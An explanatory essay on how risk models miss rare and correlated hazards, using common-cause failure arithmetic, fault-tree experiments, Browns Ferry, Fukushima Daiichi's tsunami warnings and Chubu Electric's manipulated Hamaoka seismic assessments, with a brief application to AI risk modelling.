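# Organisational blind spots in assessing rare, severe and correlated hazards

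## How a risk model can miss a whole class of hazard

Organisations that run dangerous systems keep some account of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. This account is a risk model. It may be thousands of pages of calculation at a nuclear operator, or a ranked list at a health ministry or an artificial intelligence company. The things it describes are hazards, such as a flood, a fire or a piece of software with network access that nobody meant to give it. Risk models usually contain some wrong numbers, so their users add a margin. Margins help much less when the model omits a whole kind of hazard, or treats failures that share a cause as independent. Even a careful, well-documented model with either fault can underestimate the risk by a factor of a hundred.

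Faults in risk models are easiest to see in nuclear engineering, because nuclear engineers document their models in unusual detail. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident into a chain of events, gives each event a probability and combines the probabilities into an overall estimate. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the method's first full-scope use was the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975, an attempt to estimate how often American power reactors would have severe accidents and how much harm would follow.

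### From a list to a number

The analyst starts by listing initiating events, which are disturbances a plant has to cope with, such as a broken pipe or a loss of grid power, and then draws an event tree for each one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as forward-looking analysis, in which the analyst starts from the disturbance and asks whether each safeguard works in turn. The tree branches at every answer and ends in outcomes such as safe shutdown or a damaged core.

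To estimate how likely a safeguard is to fail, the analyst draws a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure (such as "no backup power") to the broken components, human errors and outside events that could cause it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur together, and an OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough. When the probabilities are small, the analyst can add them at an OR gate and multiply them at an AND gate. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along a branch of the event tree gives the frequency of that accident sequence. The final result is the total frequency of all the harmful sequences.

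Risk models are attractive because they can estimate the probability of a meltdown even if nobody has ever seen one. Engineers count common failures, such as those of pumps and valves, and multiply their probabilities to estimate that of the rare event. Three errors can make the estimate wrong.

A hazard may be absent from the list. It then has no tree and no probability, and it enters the total as zero.

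An analyst may also list a hazard but screen it out as too unlikely or too minor to matter. Some screening is unavoidable, since a reactor has too many conceivable accident sequences to analyse them all. But the judgement can be wrong, and small contributions add up. If an analyst drops a hundred hazards because each would cause an accident only once in a million years, together they would cause one every 10,000 years, which may well be more often than all the hazards kept in the model combined.

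The remaining error is to treat failures as independent when they are not. Multiplying the probabilities of two failures gives the chance of both only if one failure leaves the chance of the other unchanged. Otherwise, the chance of both is the probability of the first failure times the probability of the second given the first, and that second probability can be close to one. Mortgage investors made this mistake before 2008 when they treated loan defaults as largely independent.

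These errors are corrected in different ways. If a hazard is missing from the model, someone who knows about it has to add it. If it was screened out, there is at least a written judgement that a reviewer can reopen. If the model wrongly treats systems as independent, a walk around the site will often show what they have in common.

### Two generators and a flood

Consider a site that loses grid power once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both generators fail together 1 time in 10,000, and total blackout has a frequency of

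0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000005 a year,

or once in 200,000 years.

Real generators share things: a fuel supplier, a maintenance crew who may make the same mistake twice, a design flaw. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to represent it is the beta-factor model. It splits each generator's failure probability, q, into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that disable every generator at once, and the rest, 1 − β, from causes peculiar to one machine. Both generators then fail with a probability of approximately

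((1 − β)q)² + βq.

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, meaning a tenth of failures are shared, this comes to 0.000081 + 0.001 = 0.001081. Multiplying by 0.05 gives a blackout frequency of about 0.000054 a year, almost all of it from the shared term. This is nearly eleven times the first answer.

Now suppose that a flood takes out the grid connection and both generators once in 1,000 years, and that nobody put floods on the list. The true frequency is then 0.000054 + 0.001, or about 0.00105 a year. That is about once in 950 years, roughly 200 times the original estimate.

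The natural response to a worrying blackout frequency is to buy another generator. The table gives the number of blackouts expected per year with two, three and four generators.

| Generators | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared | Shared failures and the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000005 | 0.000054 | 0.00105 |
| 3 | 0.00000005 | 0.000050 | 0.00105 |
| 4 | 0.0000000005 | 0.000050 | 0.00105 |

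If generator failures were independent, two more generators would make the site ten thousand times safer. With shared failures included, they lower the frequency by about 7 per cent, because the shared term (0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005) does not depend on the number of generators. Including the flood as well reduces the improvement to less than half a per cent. The money would be better spent on a generator of a different make, or one on higher ground.

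Operating experience does little to reveal the flood hazard either. A site that has such a flood on average once in 1,000 years has a 96 per cent chance of running for forty years without one. In *Fukushima, risk, and probability*, the sociologist Perrow (2011) accordingly gave no weight to the forty years that Fukushima Daiichi's operator had gone without a direct tsunami hit.

Dependence can also come from the analyst's ignorance. Suppose both generators are the same model and the figure of 1 in 100 comes from a single set of records. If those records are misleading, the estimate is wrong for both machines. If the true failure probability is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019, the average is still 0.01, but the average chance that both fail is 0.000181 instead of 0.0001, even with no physical link between them. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call this the state-of-knowledge correlation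 in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, the NRC's manual on the subject. Most current software can allow for this correlation, but no software can add the flood if the analyst has left it out of the model.

### What an uncertainty range covers

Analysts usually give each input a spread of plausible values, carry the spreads through the calculation and report a range rather than a single number. That range reflects uncertainty in the inputs, but readers can easily mistake it for one that covers everything the analysts might have got wrong.

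Drouin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that come from limited knowledge. Parameter uncertainty concerns the value of an input, such as a generator's failure rate. Model uncertainty concerns how to represent something, such as the behaviour of a reactor's coolant pump seals after they lose cooling. Completeness uncertainty concerns contributors to risk that are not in the model. The calculated range for a risk estimate reflects only the uncertainties entered into the model, so a hazard left out of the model cannot widen that range.

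The Reactor Safety Study gave its results an uncertainty factor of 5 in either direction. In the generator example, the same factor around the first blackout estimate gives a range from 0.000001 to 0.000025 a year. The estimate that includes shared failures is about twice the top of that range, and the estimate that includes the flood is about forty times the top. Better data on generators would narrow the range but still leave it too low.

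Drouin and colleagues also divide incompleteness into known and unknown. Analysts may knowingly leave out earthquakes, or accidents during plant shutdown, because no accepted method exists or the budget ran out. They may omit fires started by earthquakes because they believe these add negligible risk. They leave out other mechanisms because nobody has recognised them, or because specialists cannot agree on how to model them, as with ageing equipment and the effects of how a company is organised.

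A bounding analysis is a decent remedy for a known gap. An analyst who has no flood study can assume that any water above a certain level destroys everything, choose a pessimistic frequency, and check whether the resulting risk is still small. This works only if somebody has thought of floods. For omissions that nobody has recognised, the NRC relies on cruder protection, including safety margins and a programme of monitoring and correction once the plant is running.

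How well this method works depends on how many of the hazards people can list in advance. Jackson and colleagues think the assumption that hazards can be listed this way is reasonable for engineered systems with well-understood parts, but a poor fit, without heavy adaptation, for AI systems that act in open-ended settings. False independence also occurs in AI risk modelling. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between the probabilities of different events.

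Even for the quantities a model does include, experts set their ranges too narrowly. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, reviewed experiments in which people gave bounds that they were 98 per cent sure contained the true value. The true value should have fallen outside those bounds 2 per cent of the time, but it did so 20 to 50 per cent of the time. In another test they describe, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers estimated the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and gave bounds meant to have an even chance of containing the true height. None of their ranges contained it.

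### The pruned fault tree

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether a reviewer would notice a missing branch, using the familiar example of a car that will not start.

The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems". One group of college students saw the full tree, a second saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All three groups estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed because a car would not start belonged to each branch. The instructions included a warning that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

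Anyone who noticed that causes were missing from the tree should have counted them under "all other problems". The experimenters could work out how large that branch should be by adding what people with the full tree had assigned to the deleted branches and to "other". Slovic and colleagues report the results of a later test the experimenters ran on professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

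| Who saw a pruned tree | Branches removed | Share "other" should have had | Share it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students gave most of the missing branches' probability to the branches still shown. The 29 students assigned 43.2 per cent to the battery, compared with 26.4 per cent on the full tree, and 30.9 per cent to the fuel system, compared with 19.3 per cent. A second study repeated the finding. More worryingly, it also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all.

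Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems slightly harsh. The mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share into "other", while students with the same tree moved a sixth. But the mechanics still missed well over half of it, even though they repaired cars for a living. The groups were small, and answering a questionnaire about a car is very different from assessing a reactor. The participants were also reading a tree that somebody else had drawn, so the experiment is better evidence about boards, regulators and reviewers who receive a finished model than about the engineers who build one.

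The reason for this is less certain. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate three explanations: that the missing causes do not come to mind, that the branches are ambiguous, and that people find the tree they are given credible. If credibility is the reason, that would be a problem for organisations, because a more professional-looking model would be harder to doubt.

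### Browns Ferry and the Lewis review

On 22 March 1975, seven months before the Reactor Safety Study came out, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing a hole in a wall after running new cables through it. They used a candle to check the temporary seal for air leaks, and the flame ignited the sealing material, which the NRC described in its bulletin on the fire as "highly combustible".

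The hole led from the cable spreading room, below the control room, into the reactor building. Power and control cables for both the safety systems and their backups ran through it. Lochbaum (2016) recounts in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that the fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor and most of those of its neighbour. He sees the loss of most layers of protection to a fire started by one candle as exposing a weakness in defence in depth, the practice of layering protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

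Five and a half hours in, the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves and could no longer keep the pressure low. The only pump still supplying water was meant for another purpose and was too small for the long run. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely. The plant stayed out of service for about 18 months. Nuclear Engineering International puts the indirect cost at $300 million to $500 million in 1976 dollars, compared with about $10 million in direct losses. American plants then had to keep redundant safety cables at least 20 feet apart or protect them against fire by other means.

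The hazard behind the Browns Ferry fire had been foreseen. The plant was already under rules for separating cables, meant to stop a fire in one cable tray from disabling redundant systems, and the builders had broken those rules. *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976), the NRC's own review of the lessons, nevertheless leans somewhat towards the view that nobody could have foreseen the hazard, because the plant's construction permit dated from 1966 and many things that looked evident after the fire had not been evident then.

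The Reactor Safety Study nonetheless gave fire very little weight. The study team had screened out fires, earthquakes and accidents begun by human action, concluding that they added a negligible amount to the risk. In 1977 the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found that a reader of the study would not come away thinking of fire as an important way for an accident to start. The group was "unconvinced" by the conclusion that these hazards added so little to the risk.

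NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* did deal with shared causes, and one of its appendices sets out techniques for putting bounds on "common mode" failures. Lewis and colleagues still judged the treatment inadequate, and a passage about the Browns Ferry fire suggests why. The study team had tried to calculate how close the fire came to melting the core. Seven relief valves had failed early. The last four failed after five and a half hours, when the shared tank that supplied their compressed air ran out. The team instead assumed that these four failed at random after an average of five and a half hours, which gives a 63 per cent chance that they would fail sooner, when the reactor was boiling off water faster and the danger was greater. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to watching a car cover 250 miles on a full tank and concluding that it has about one chance in seven of covering 500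 on the next.

The group could not tell whether the study's estimate of core melt was too high or too low. Poor handling of shared causes lowered the estimate, while cautious regulatory assumptions raised it, as did leaving out operators' ability to improvise, which had saved Browns Ferry. The group was certain, though, that the study's uncertainty range, a factor of 5, was too narrow. The study team had examined two reactors closely and extended the results to 98 others without estimating the extra uncertainty.

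The reviewers disagreed about completeness. They accepted that no set of trees can be complete in a mathematical sense, and asked whether analysts could show with reasonable assurance that the omissions were small. Some members thought that unidentified sequences might at most multiply the risk by a small factor, and noted that since 1975 nobody had found a new sequence that doubled it. Others had what the report calls a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method to a nuclear plant well enough to show with high confidence that a core melt was much rarer than operating experience alone could establish.

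The group still considered probabilistic risk assessment sound and urged the NRC to use it more, and faster. It also complained that the study had correctly identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, but the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect this.

Their sharpest criticisms were that the calculations were so hard to follow that outside experts could barely check them, that the peer review had been inadequate, and that the Executive Summary, by far the part most widely read by the public and policy makers, played down the uncertainties. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, said the group had found little that EPRI's own 1975 reviews had not. In response to the group's criticisms, the NRC issued a policy statement agreeing that the peer review had been inadequate and withdrawing any explicit or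 implicit endorsement it had given the Executive Summary.

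## Fukushima Daiichi: an earthquake and tsunami that disabled the backups together

The flood in the two-generator example closely resembles what happened at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant on Japan's Pacific coast with six reactors and thirteen backup generators. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and about 45 minutes later a tsunami knocked out every working generator but one. Over the next three days, fuel overheated and melted in the three reactors that had been running. The Japanese government later estimated that the radioactive release into the air was about 15 per cent of Chernobyl's. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated three years before the accident that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site.

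### A site ten metres above the sea

The site originally stood 30 to 35 metres above the sea. Before building, TEPCO dug away more than 20 metres of soil and rock, which left the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres and those of Units 5 and 6 at 13 metres. (Engineers there measure heights from a harbour datum about 0.7 metres below mean sea level.) The seawater cooling pumps stood at 4 metres. Digging down reached firmer ground, but TEPCO lowered the site mainly to make cooling water cheaper to pump, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015).

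A plant's design basis is the set of events, with their assumed severity, that it must withstand. For tsunamis, TEPCO used 3.1 metres, the level a tide gauge 50 km to the south had recorded after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. Large earthquakes occur along the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan, but there was no record of one in the stretch directly off Fukushima, so TEPCO assumed that none would happen there.

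The IAEA objects that accepted practice abroad was to take the largest earthquake on record, increase its magnitude and assume it occurred at the point nearest the site. Earthquakes in Chile in 1960 (magnitude 9.5) and Alaska in 1964 (magnitude 9.2) had also shown that this kind of plate boundary could produce earthquakes above magnitude 9. The criticism is somewhat unfair to the engineers of 1966, since the agency's own guide to the practice appeared in 1979, when the plant was nearly complete. It is fairer when applied to the later period, because TEPCO did not reassess the tsunami hazard until 2002.

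That year the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunami heights. The analyst starts with a fixed list of earthquake zones based on past tsunamis, varies the position, depth and angle of each fault, simulates the waves and keeps the worst result. TEPCO ran 145 simulations and got a maximum height of 5.7 metres. None of the eight zones on the list covered the trench off Fukushima, so no number of simulations could have included a tsunami that started there.

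| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at the plant | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tide gauge record of the 1960 Chilean tsunami | 3.1 m | Put the seawater pumps at 4 m |
| 2002 | Standard method | 5.7 m | Raised the pumps or their motors |
| 2008 | Large earthquake in the trench off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 m at the pumps, up to 15.7 m at the south end | Asked for more study |
| 2008–09 | Reconstruction of the tsunami of 869 | 8.7–9.2 m | Asked for more study |
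| 2009 | Standard method, with better sea-floor and tide data | 6.1 m | Raised the pumps again |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 13 m at the shore, about 15.5 m on site | |

The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew that TEPCO had raised its tsunami estimate, but it did not ask for the new figures, review them or change the plant's licence. On the day of the accident, the plant's legal design tsunami height was still 3.1 metres.

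### What the risk assessments left out

TEPCO also had probabilistic risk assessments for its reactors. The one for Unit 1, issued in November 2010, put the frequency of core damage at 0.000000039 a year, or about once in 26 million years. Total blackout accounted for 6 per cent of that, or about once in 400 million years.

These figures covered equipment failures and mistakes inside a single reactor. They left out tsunamis, earthquakes, fires, flooding from burst pipes, accidents in the pools that hold spent fuel, and any event that struck several reactors at once. NISA had asked operators in 2006 to assess earthquakes as well, but TEPCO had not finished. The figures therefore also left out an earthquake and tsunami occurring together, although large tsunamis in Japan usually follow large earthquakes, which makes the two a clear example of correlated hazards.

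Two assumptions kept the blackout figure low. TEPCO's analysts gave a 95 per cent chance of restoring grid power within 30 minutes, and they assumed that a reactor without power could draw it from a neighbouring reactor. Both assumptions are reasonable if a transformer breaks, but they fail when an earthquake brings down the power lines and a tsunami floods both reactors.

TEPCO could have noticed that its risk figures were too low. The IAEA notes that they were at least a hundred times lower than those for similar reactors elsewhere. In 1991 a corroded seawater pipe had also leaked into the basement of Unit 1's turbine building and flooded a generator room. The agency estimates from that one incident that floods would reach the generators, batteries and switchgear in these basements at least once in 1,000 reactor-years, and would probably then melt the core. That is about 25,000 times TEPCO's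 total for all causes. One flooded room is weak evidence for how often all of them would flood, but even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, TEPCO's total would still be far too low.

In July 2006, TEPCO engineers presented a trial calculation at an international conference in which a tsunami higher than 10 metres would strike the plant once every 100,000 to one million years. The company treated this as a test of a new method, not as an estimate of the real risk. But even these low frequencies were 25 to 250 times higher than the frequency TEPCO later published for core damage at Unit 1 from all causes combined.

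In 1992 the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government advisory body, concluded that the risk from Japanese reactors was already low enough. It did not ask operators to assess floods or earthquakes, and nobody else required them to. The narrow assessments that followed gave very low estimates of risk, which the IAEA thinks made everyone more confident.

### 11 March 2011

The earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m., and the running reactors shut down automatically. Reactors keep producing heat after shutdown, so the plant still needed electricity to cool them.

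Seven power lines ran to the site, but six came from the same substation and several shared pylons. One line was out of service for maintenance. The earthquake disabled the other six through damaged breakers, arcing and a pylon whose collapse cut both lines serving Units 5 and 6. In terms of the beta-factor model, nearly all the risk of losing these lines in an earthquake was shared.

Twelve of the thirteen generators were available, and all twelve started. The parliamentary inquiry into the accident later suspected that the earthquake had damaged generators or pipes at Unit 1, but the IAEA rejects this because the plant's records show the generators stopping just after the seawater pumps did. The shaking had exceeded even the revised design values at three units, by about a quarter at Unit 2, without serious damage. Engineers usually make structures strong enough to survive somewhat more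 shaking than they planned for. Flood damage, however, can jump from nothing to a filled basement once a wave is just high enough to enter a doorway, which nuclear engineers call a cliff-edge effect.

| Generators | Position | Cooling | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six at Units 1 to 4 (one already out for inspection) | Turbine building basements | Seawater | Flooded |
| Two at Units 2 and 4 | Ground floor of a shared building | Air | Stayed dry, but their switchboards in the basement flooded |
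| Two at Unit 5 | Turbine building basement | Seawater | Lost their cooling pumps |
| Two at Unit 6 | Reactor building basement | Seawater | Lost their cooling pumps |
| One at Unit 6 | Ground floor of a separate building | Air | Kept running |

The Unit 6 generator kept supplying power only because it needed no seawater pump, stood on the ground floor where the site was 3 metres higher, and fed switchgear that stayed dry. The air-cooled generators at Units 2 and 4 also still worked, but could not deliver their power. Operators used the Unit 6 generator to supply Unit 5 as well, and brought both reactors safely to cold shutdown. This was easier because both reactors had been off for maintenance and were producing less heat.

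Luck also partly explains why the plant had air-cooled generators. TEPCO added all three in the 1990s and chose air cooling because the seawater system had no spare capacity. It had not systematically studied what a single cause could disable, so it put two of the new generators above ground but left their switchboards in the basement.

Batteries should have kept the instruments and some valves working for at least eight hours. Those at Units 1, 2 and 4 were in basements and flooded, while Unit 3's, on a slightly higher half-floor, lasted about 30 hours. Losing battery power affected Unit 1 most. Its cooling system could run for hours without pumps, but the control logic treated a loss of battery power as a possible pipe break and closed the valves. Without working instruments, the operators did not realise that the system had stopped. Fuel damage began at Unit 1 three or four hours after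 the earthquake, compared with about 43 hours at Unit 3 and 77 at Unit 2, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), by nuclear policy analysts James Acton and Mark Hibbs.

Accidents at some reactors then caused damage at others. An explosion at Unit 1 destroyed a cable and a hose that workers had just laid to Unit 2. Hydrogen from Unit 3 probably reached the Unit 4 building through shared ventilation pipes and exploded there, although Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor. The emergency plans had assumed that if one reactor had an accident, the neighbouring reactors would be working normally and could help.

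### What people knew beforehand

The oldest evidence was the Jogan tsunami of 869, which left sand far inland on the plains north of the plant. In 2001 geologists concluded from these deposits that tsunamis of that size came every 800 to 1,100 years, and more than 1,100 years had passed since Jogan. The location of the earthquake that caused it remained uncertain. In 2008 a team led by Kenji Satake proposed a source off Miyagi and Fukushima, and TEPCO used it to calculate waves of about 9 metres, below the main buildings but far above the seawater pumps. TEPCO then dug for deposits at five places along the coast, and found them at the two north of the plant but not at the three to the south. It decided that these results did not quite fit the proposed source and that more research was needed. In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura told a government panel reviewing the plant's earthquake safety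 that it ought to take the Jogan earthquake into account, but NISA let the review proceed without it.

The second warning came from France in December 1999, when a storm drove water over the defences of the Blayais nuclear plant on the Gironde estuary. Two reactors partly flooded, including rooms that held safety equipment, and the site briefly lost outside power and road access. Its operator, EDF, then re-examined the flood risk at all 19 of its sites. It raised dykes, fitted watertight doors, sealed the openings where pipes and cables entered buildings, and planned for emergencies in which help could not reach a plant. TEPCO reviewed the incident and did nothing comparable. It also reviewed the December 2004 tsunami, which flooded seawater pumps at the Madras plant in India, but ended that review because the event had the lowest rating on the international severity scale. The Indian operator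 had meanwhile moved equipment higher and built a wall.

TEPCO could learn from its own accidents. After an earthquake hit its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, it built earthquake-resistant emergency centres at all its plants and fitted connections so that fire engines could pump water into reactors. Workers at Fukushima Daiichi relied on both in 2011.

The third warning came from the government's earthquake forecasters. In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion said a tsunami-producing earthquake of about magnitude 8 could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. It put the chance within 30 years at about 20 per cent for the whole trench and about 6 per cent for any particular stretch. Another government body, the Central Disaster Management Council, considered the forecast but chose to plan only for earthquakes with historical precedents. The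 forecasters later rated their confidence in the probability as fairly low.

After the Madras incident, NISA set up a study group with the power companies. In May 2006, TEPCO told the group that a 14-metre wave would flood the buildings of Unit 5 and cut off all power. NISA did not order any protection. From then on, NISA and TEPCO both knew that a wave above ground level could black out the plant, and the disagreement was only about whether such a wave would come.

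TEPCO's engineers studied that question in 2008, because a review of the plant's earthquake safety was under way and they expected to have to take the 2002 forecast into account. They took the model of an earthquake that had caused a 38-metre tsunami further north in 1896 and moved it to the trench off Fukushima, which gave a tsunami height of 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. In June they showed the result to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, and in July he decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter before TEPCO built anything. TEPCO set up an internal working group on tsunami measures in August 2010. It told NISA about the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

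Asking for more study was defensible, but it seems much harder to defend TEPCO's failure to take interim precautions, such as sealing the basement doors or keeping spare batteries on higher ground. The IAEA makes the same criticism.

### Onagawa and Tokai

The Onagawa plant, run by Tohoku Electric, is about 120 km north of Fukushima Daiichi and closer to the earthquake. According to the IAEA, the tsunami there reached 13.8 metres. The main buildings stood at 14.8 metres, and all three reactors shut down safely.

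Tohoku Electric's first tsunami estimate for Onagawa, made in 1970, was 2 to 3 metres, although people often present the company as having got the science right. The estimate came from historical records, as TEPCO's did, but Tohoku Electric built the plant nearly 12 metres above it. Japanese accounts credit Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company, who knew of the Jogan tsunami and insisted on high ground. The company later raised its estimate to 9.1 metres and then to 13.6. It could get close to the right answer with the standard method because the method's list of earthquake zones included the one that mattered most for Onagawa.

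Onagawa still had a narrow escape. Its expected margin of nearly 12 metres turned out to be about one metre. Only one of its five outside power lines still worked, and seawater entered through an opening near the pumps and disabled two of Unit 2's three generators.

The operator of Tokai, a plant further south, is perhaps the better comparison with TEPCO because it responded to new information. In 2007 the local prefecture published a tsunami scenario of 5.7 metres, higher than the company's own estimate of 4.9 metres. The company decided to build a 7-metre wall around its seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres there. The wall was much smaller and cheaper than anything a 15.7-metre tsunami seemed to require, but it shows that an operator could act on a forecast that the standard method had not produced.

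### Was it preventable?

In July 2012, the parliamentary commission of inquiry chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known of the danger and put off dealing with it, and that the regulators had come to serve the industry they supervised.

Acton and Hibbs reach a similar conclusion from a comparison with other countries. They argue that TEPCO and NISA paid too little attention to evidence that a great tsunami occurred about once every thousand years, did not follow up the 2008 simulations, and ignored what European plants had done after Blayais. They think the plant would have survived if it had had generators and batteries on higher ground or in watertight rooms, connections to the safety systems that stayed dry, and either better protected pumps or another way to remove heat.

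TEPCO argued in its defence that the science was unsettled. It had no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, it used the same nationally agreed method as other companies, and the disaster council and two prefectures had left out the same earthquake. Japanese seismologists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake was possible in the Japan Trench. All of this is true, but TEPCO itself weakened the defence in October 2012, when its internal reform task force conceded that the company could have taken precautions and had feared that doing so would feed public anxiety and lead to demands to shut the plant.

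Japanese courts have mostly sided with the defence. TEPCO has to compensate victims whether or not it was at fault, so the disputed cases concerned the state and individual executives.

In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled by three to one that the state was not liable to evacuees. The majority did not decide whether the 2002 forecast was reliable. It reasoned that if the government had ordered TEPCO to act on the forecast, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall sized for the predicted wave, mainly on the south-eastern side, and that the actual tsunami was much larger and also came from the east. Justice Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that the government could have required watertight buildings as well.

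A month later the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit. It found the forecast reliable enough to act on, and thought that sealing the buildings would probably have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court overturned this judgment in June 2025, holding that the executives had lacked sufficient grounds to foresee such a tsunami. In March 2025 the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of two former executives, including Muto, on criminal negligence charges. It agreed with the lower courts that the two men could not have recognised a realistic possibility of a tsunami above 10 metres. A third defendant, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died the year before.

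In these rulings, the courts decided a narrower question than whether TEPCO assessed the risk properly. The main issue in the criminal case was whether TEPCO should have shut down the reactors until it had better protection. A court will understandably want firm evidence before ruling that executives had a duty to shut down a power station. Because watertight doors cost far less than an idle plant, much weaker evidence would justify installing them.

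A rough calculation shows that even an engineer who doubted the forecast should have wanted protection against flooding. The forecast's 6 per cent in 30 years amounts to about one earthquake every 500 years off Fukushima. Suppose that in 2008 the engineer saw only a one in ten chance that the forecast was right and that such an earthquake would flood the buildings. The frequency of flooding would then be about 0.0002 a year. That is twice the IAEA's target maximum of 0.0001 a year for core damage at existing plants, and about 5,000 times TEPCO's published figure for Unit 1.

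Acton and Hibbs give too little weight to the Supreme Court majority's point that a seawall based on TEPCO's 2008 calculation might well have left the eastern side open. The calculation gave 15.7 metres only at the southern end. In front of Units 1 to 4 it gave at most 9.3 metres, which is lower than the ground there. But sealed rooms and higher switchgear work whichever direction the water comes from. The 2008 result was reason enough to install them, and one dry generator with dry switchgear was enough for two reactors. The accident was probably preventable, but this is less certain than *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* suggests.

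### Stress tests and a new regulator

In 2011 the European Union put its reactors through stress tests. In a stress test, the operator assumes increasingly high water or increasingly strong shaking and reports the point at which the plant can no longer cool its fuel. It then does the same for a loss of all power and of all cooling water, at every reactor on the site together. An ordinary assessment instead estimates how likely a flood of a given height is. Stress tests don't require agreement on a probability, so a dispute like the one over the 2002 forecast cannot hold up the work, but somebody still has to choose which hazards to test. Japan ran similar tests on its own reactors, and American regulators ordered plants to re-examine their flood risk and to keep portable pumps and generators.

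Risk assessment for several reactors at once has developed more slowly. The IAEA admitted in its study of the accident that guidance was lacking. It also noted that analysts usually counted equipment shared between reactors as an extra layer of safety, because they assumed that only one reactor would have an accident. In 2019 it published a method for assessing several reactors together.

In September 2012, Japan replaced NISA, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). New rules introduced in 2013 cover tsunamis explicitly and, unlike the old ones, require existing plants to meet new standards before they can operate. In November 2024, the NRA refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

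### Hamaoka

The hardest test of these reforms so far has been at Hamaoka, a plant about 200 km west of Tokyo, above the zone where Japan expects its next very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, closed it in 2011 at the government's request and applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors. To restart them, it had to establish the strongest shaking the plant might face.

Engineers estimate this by simulating earthquakes, using random numbers for the details of the rupture that nobody can predict. Chubu Electric told the NRA in January 2019 that it generated 20 simulated waves for each case and used the one closest to their average. Its *報告の概要* (2026), a summary of its report to the government, describes what its staff actually did. In one method, used since 2012 or earlier, they generated many sets of 20 and chose among the "average" waves of all the sets. In the other, they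 first picked a wave that suited them and then looked for 19 more that would make it seem average. In one example they had about 2,000 waves to choose from, enough to make almost any wave look typical.

The second method began as a response to the regulator, the NRA, which in May 2018 told the company to include a fault close to the site and to assume that it could rupture at a depth of 5 km instead of 8. With these assumptions, the first method no longer produced a wave that staff considered suitable. They searched for waves that stayed within the limit they had already proposed, and built sets around them.

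In September 2023 the NRA broadly approved the resulting figure of 1,200 gal, a little more than the acceleration of gravity. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that outside lawyers later examined 225 of Chubu Electric's assessments and found misconduct in at least 208. The other 17 had too few records to tell. In March 2026 the company still could not say how far the selection had changed the results.

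People inside the company had objected since August 2018 that the documents did not describe what staff were doing. Senior managers dismissed whistleblowers in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Satoru Katsuno, the president at the time, knew in 2019 of the decision not to respond to one of them, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Execs Rapped Officials over N-Plant Screening Delay* (2026). The lawyers did not link him directly to the manipulation, but they found that top management had harshly reprimanded the application team over the slow review, and they thought this might have pushed staff to manipulate the documents.

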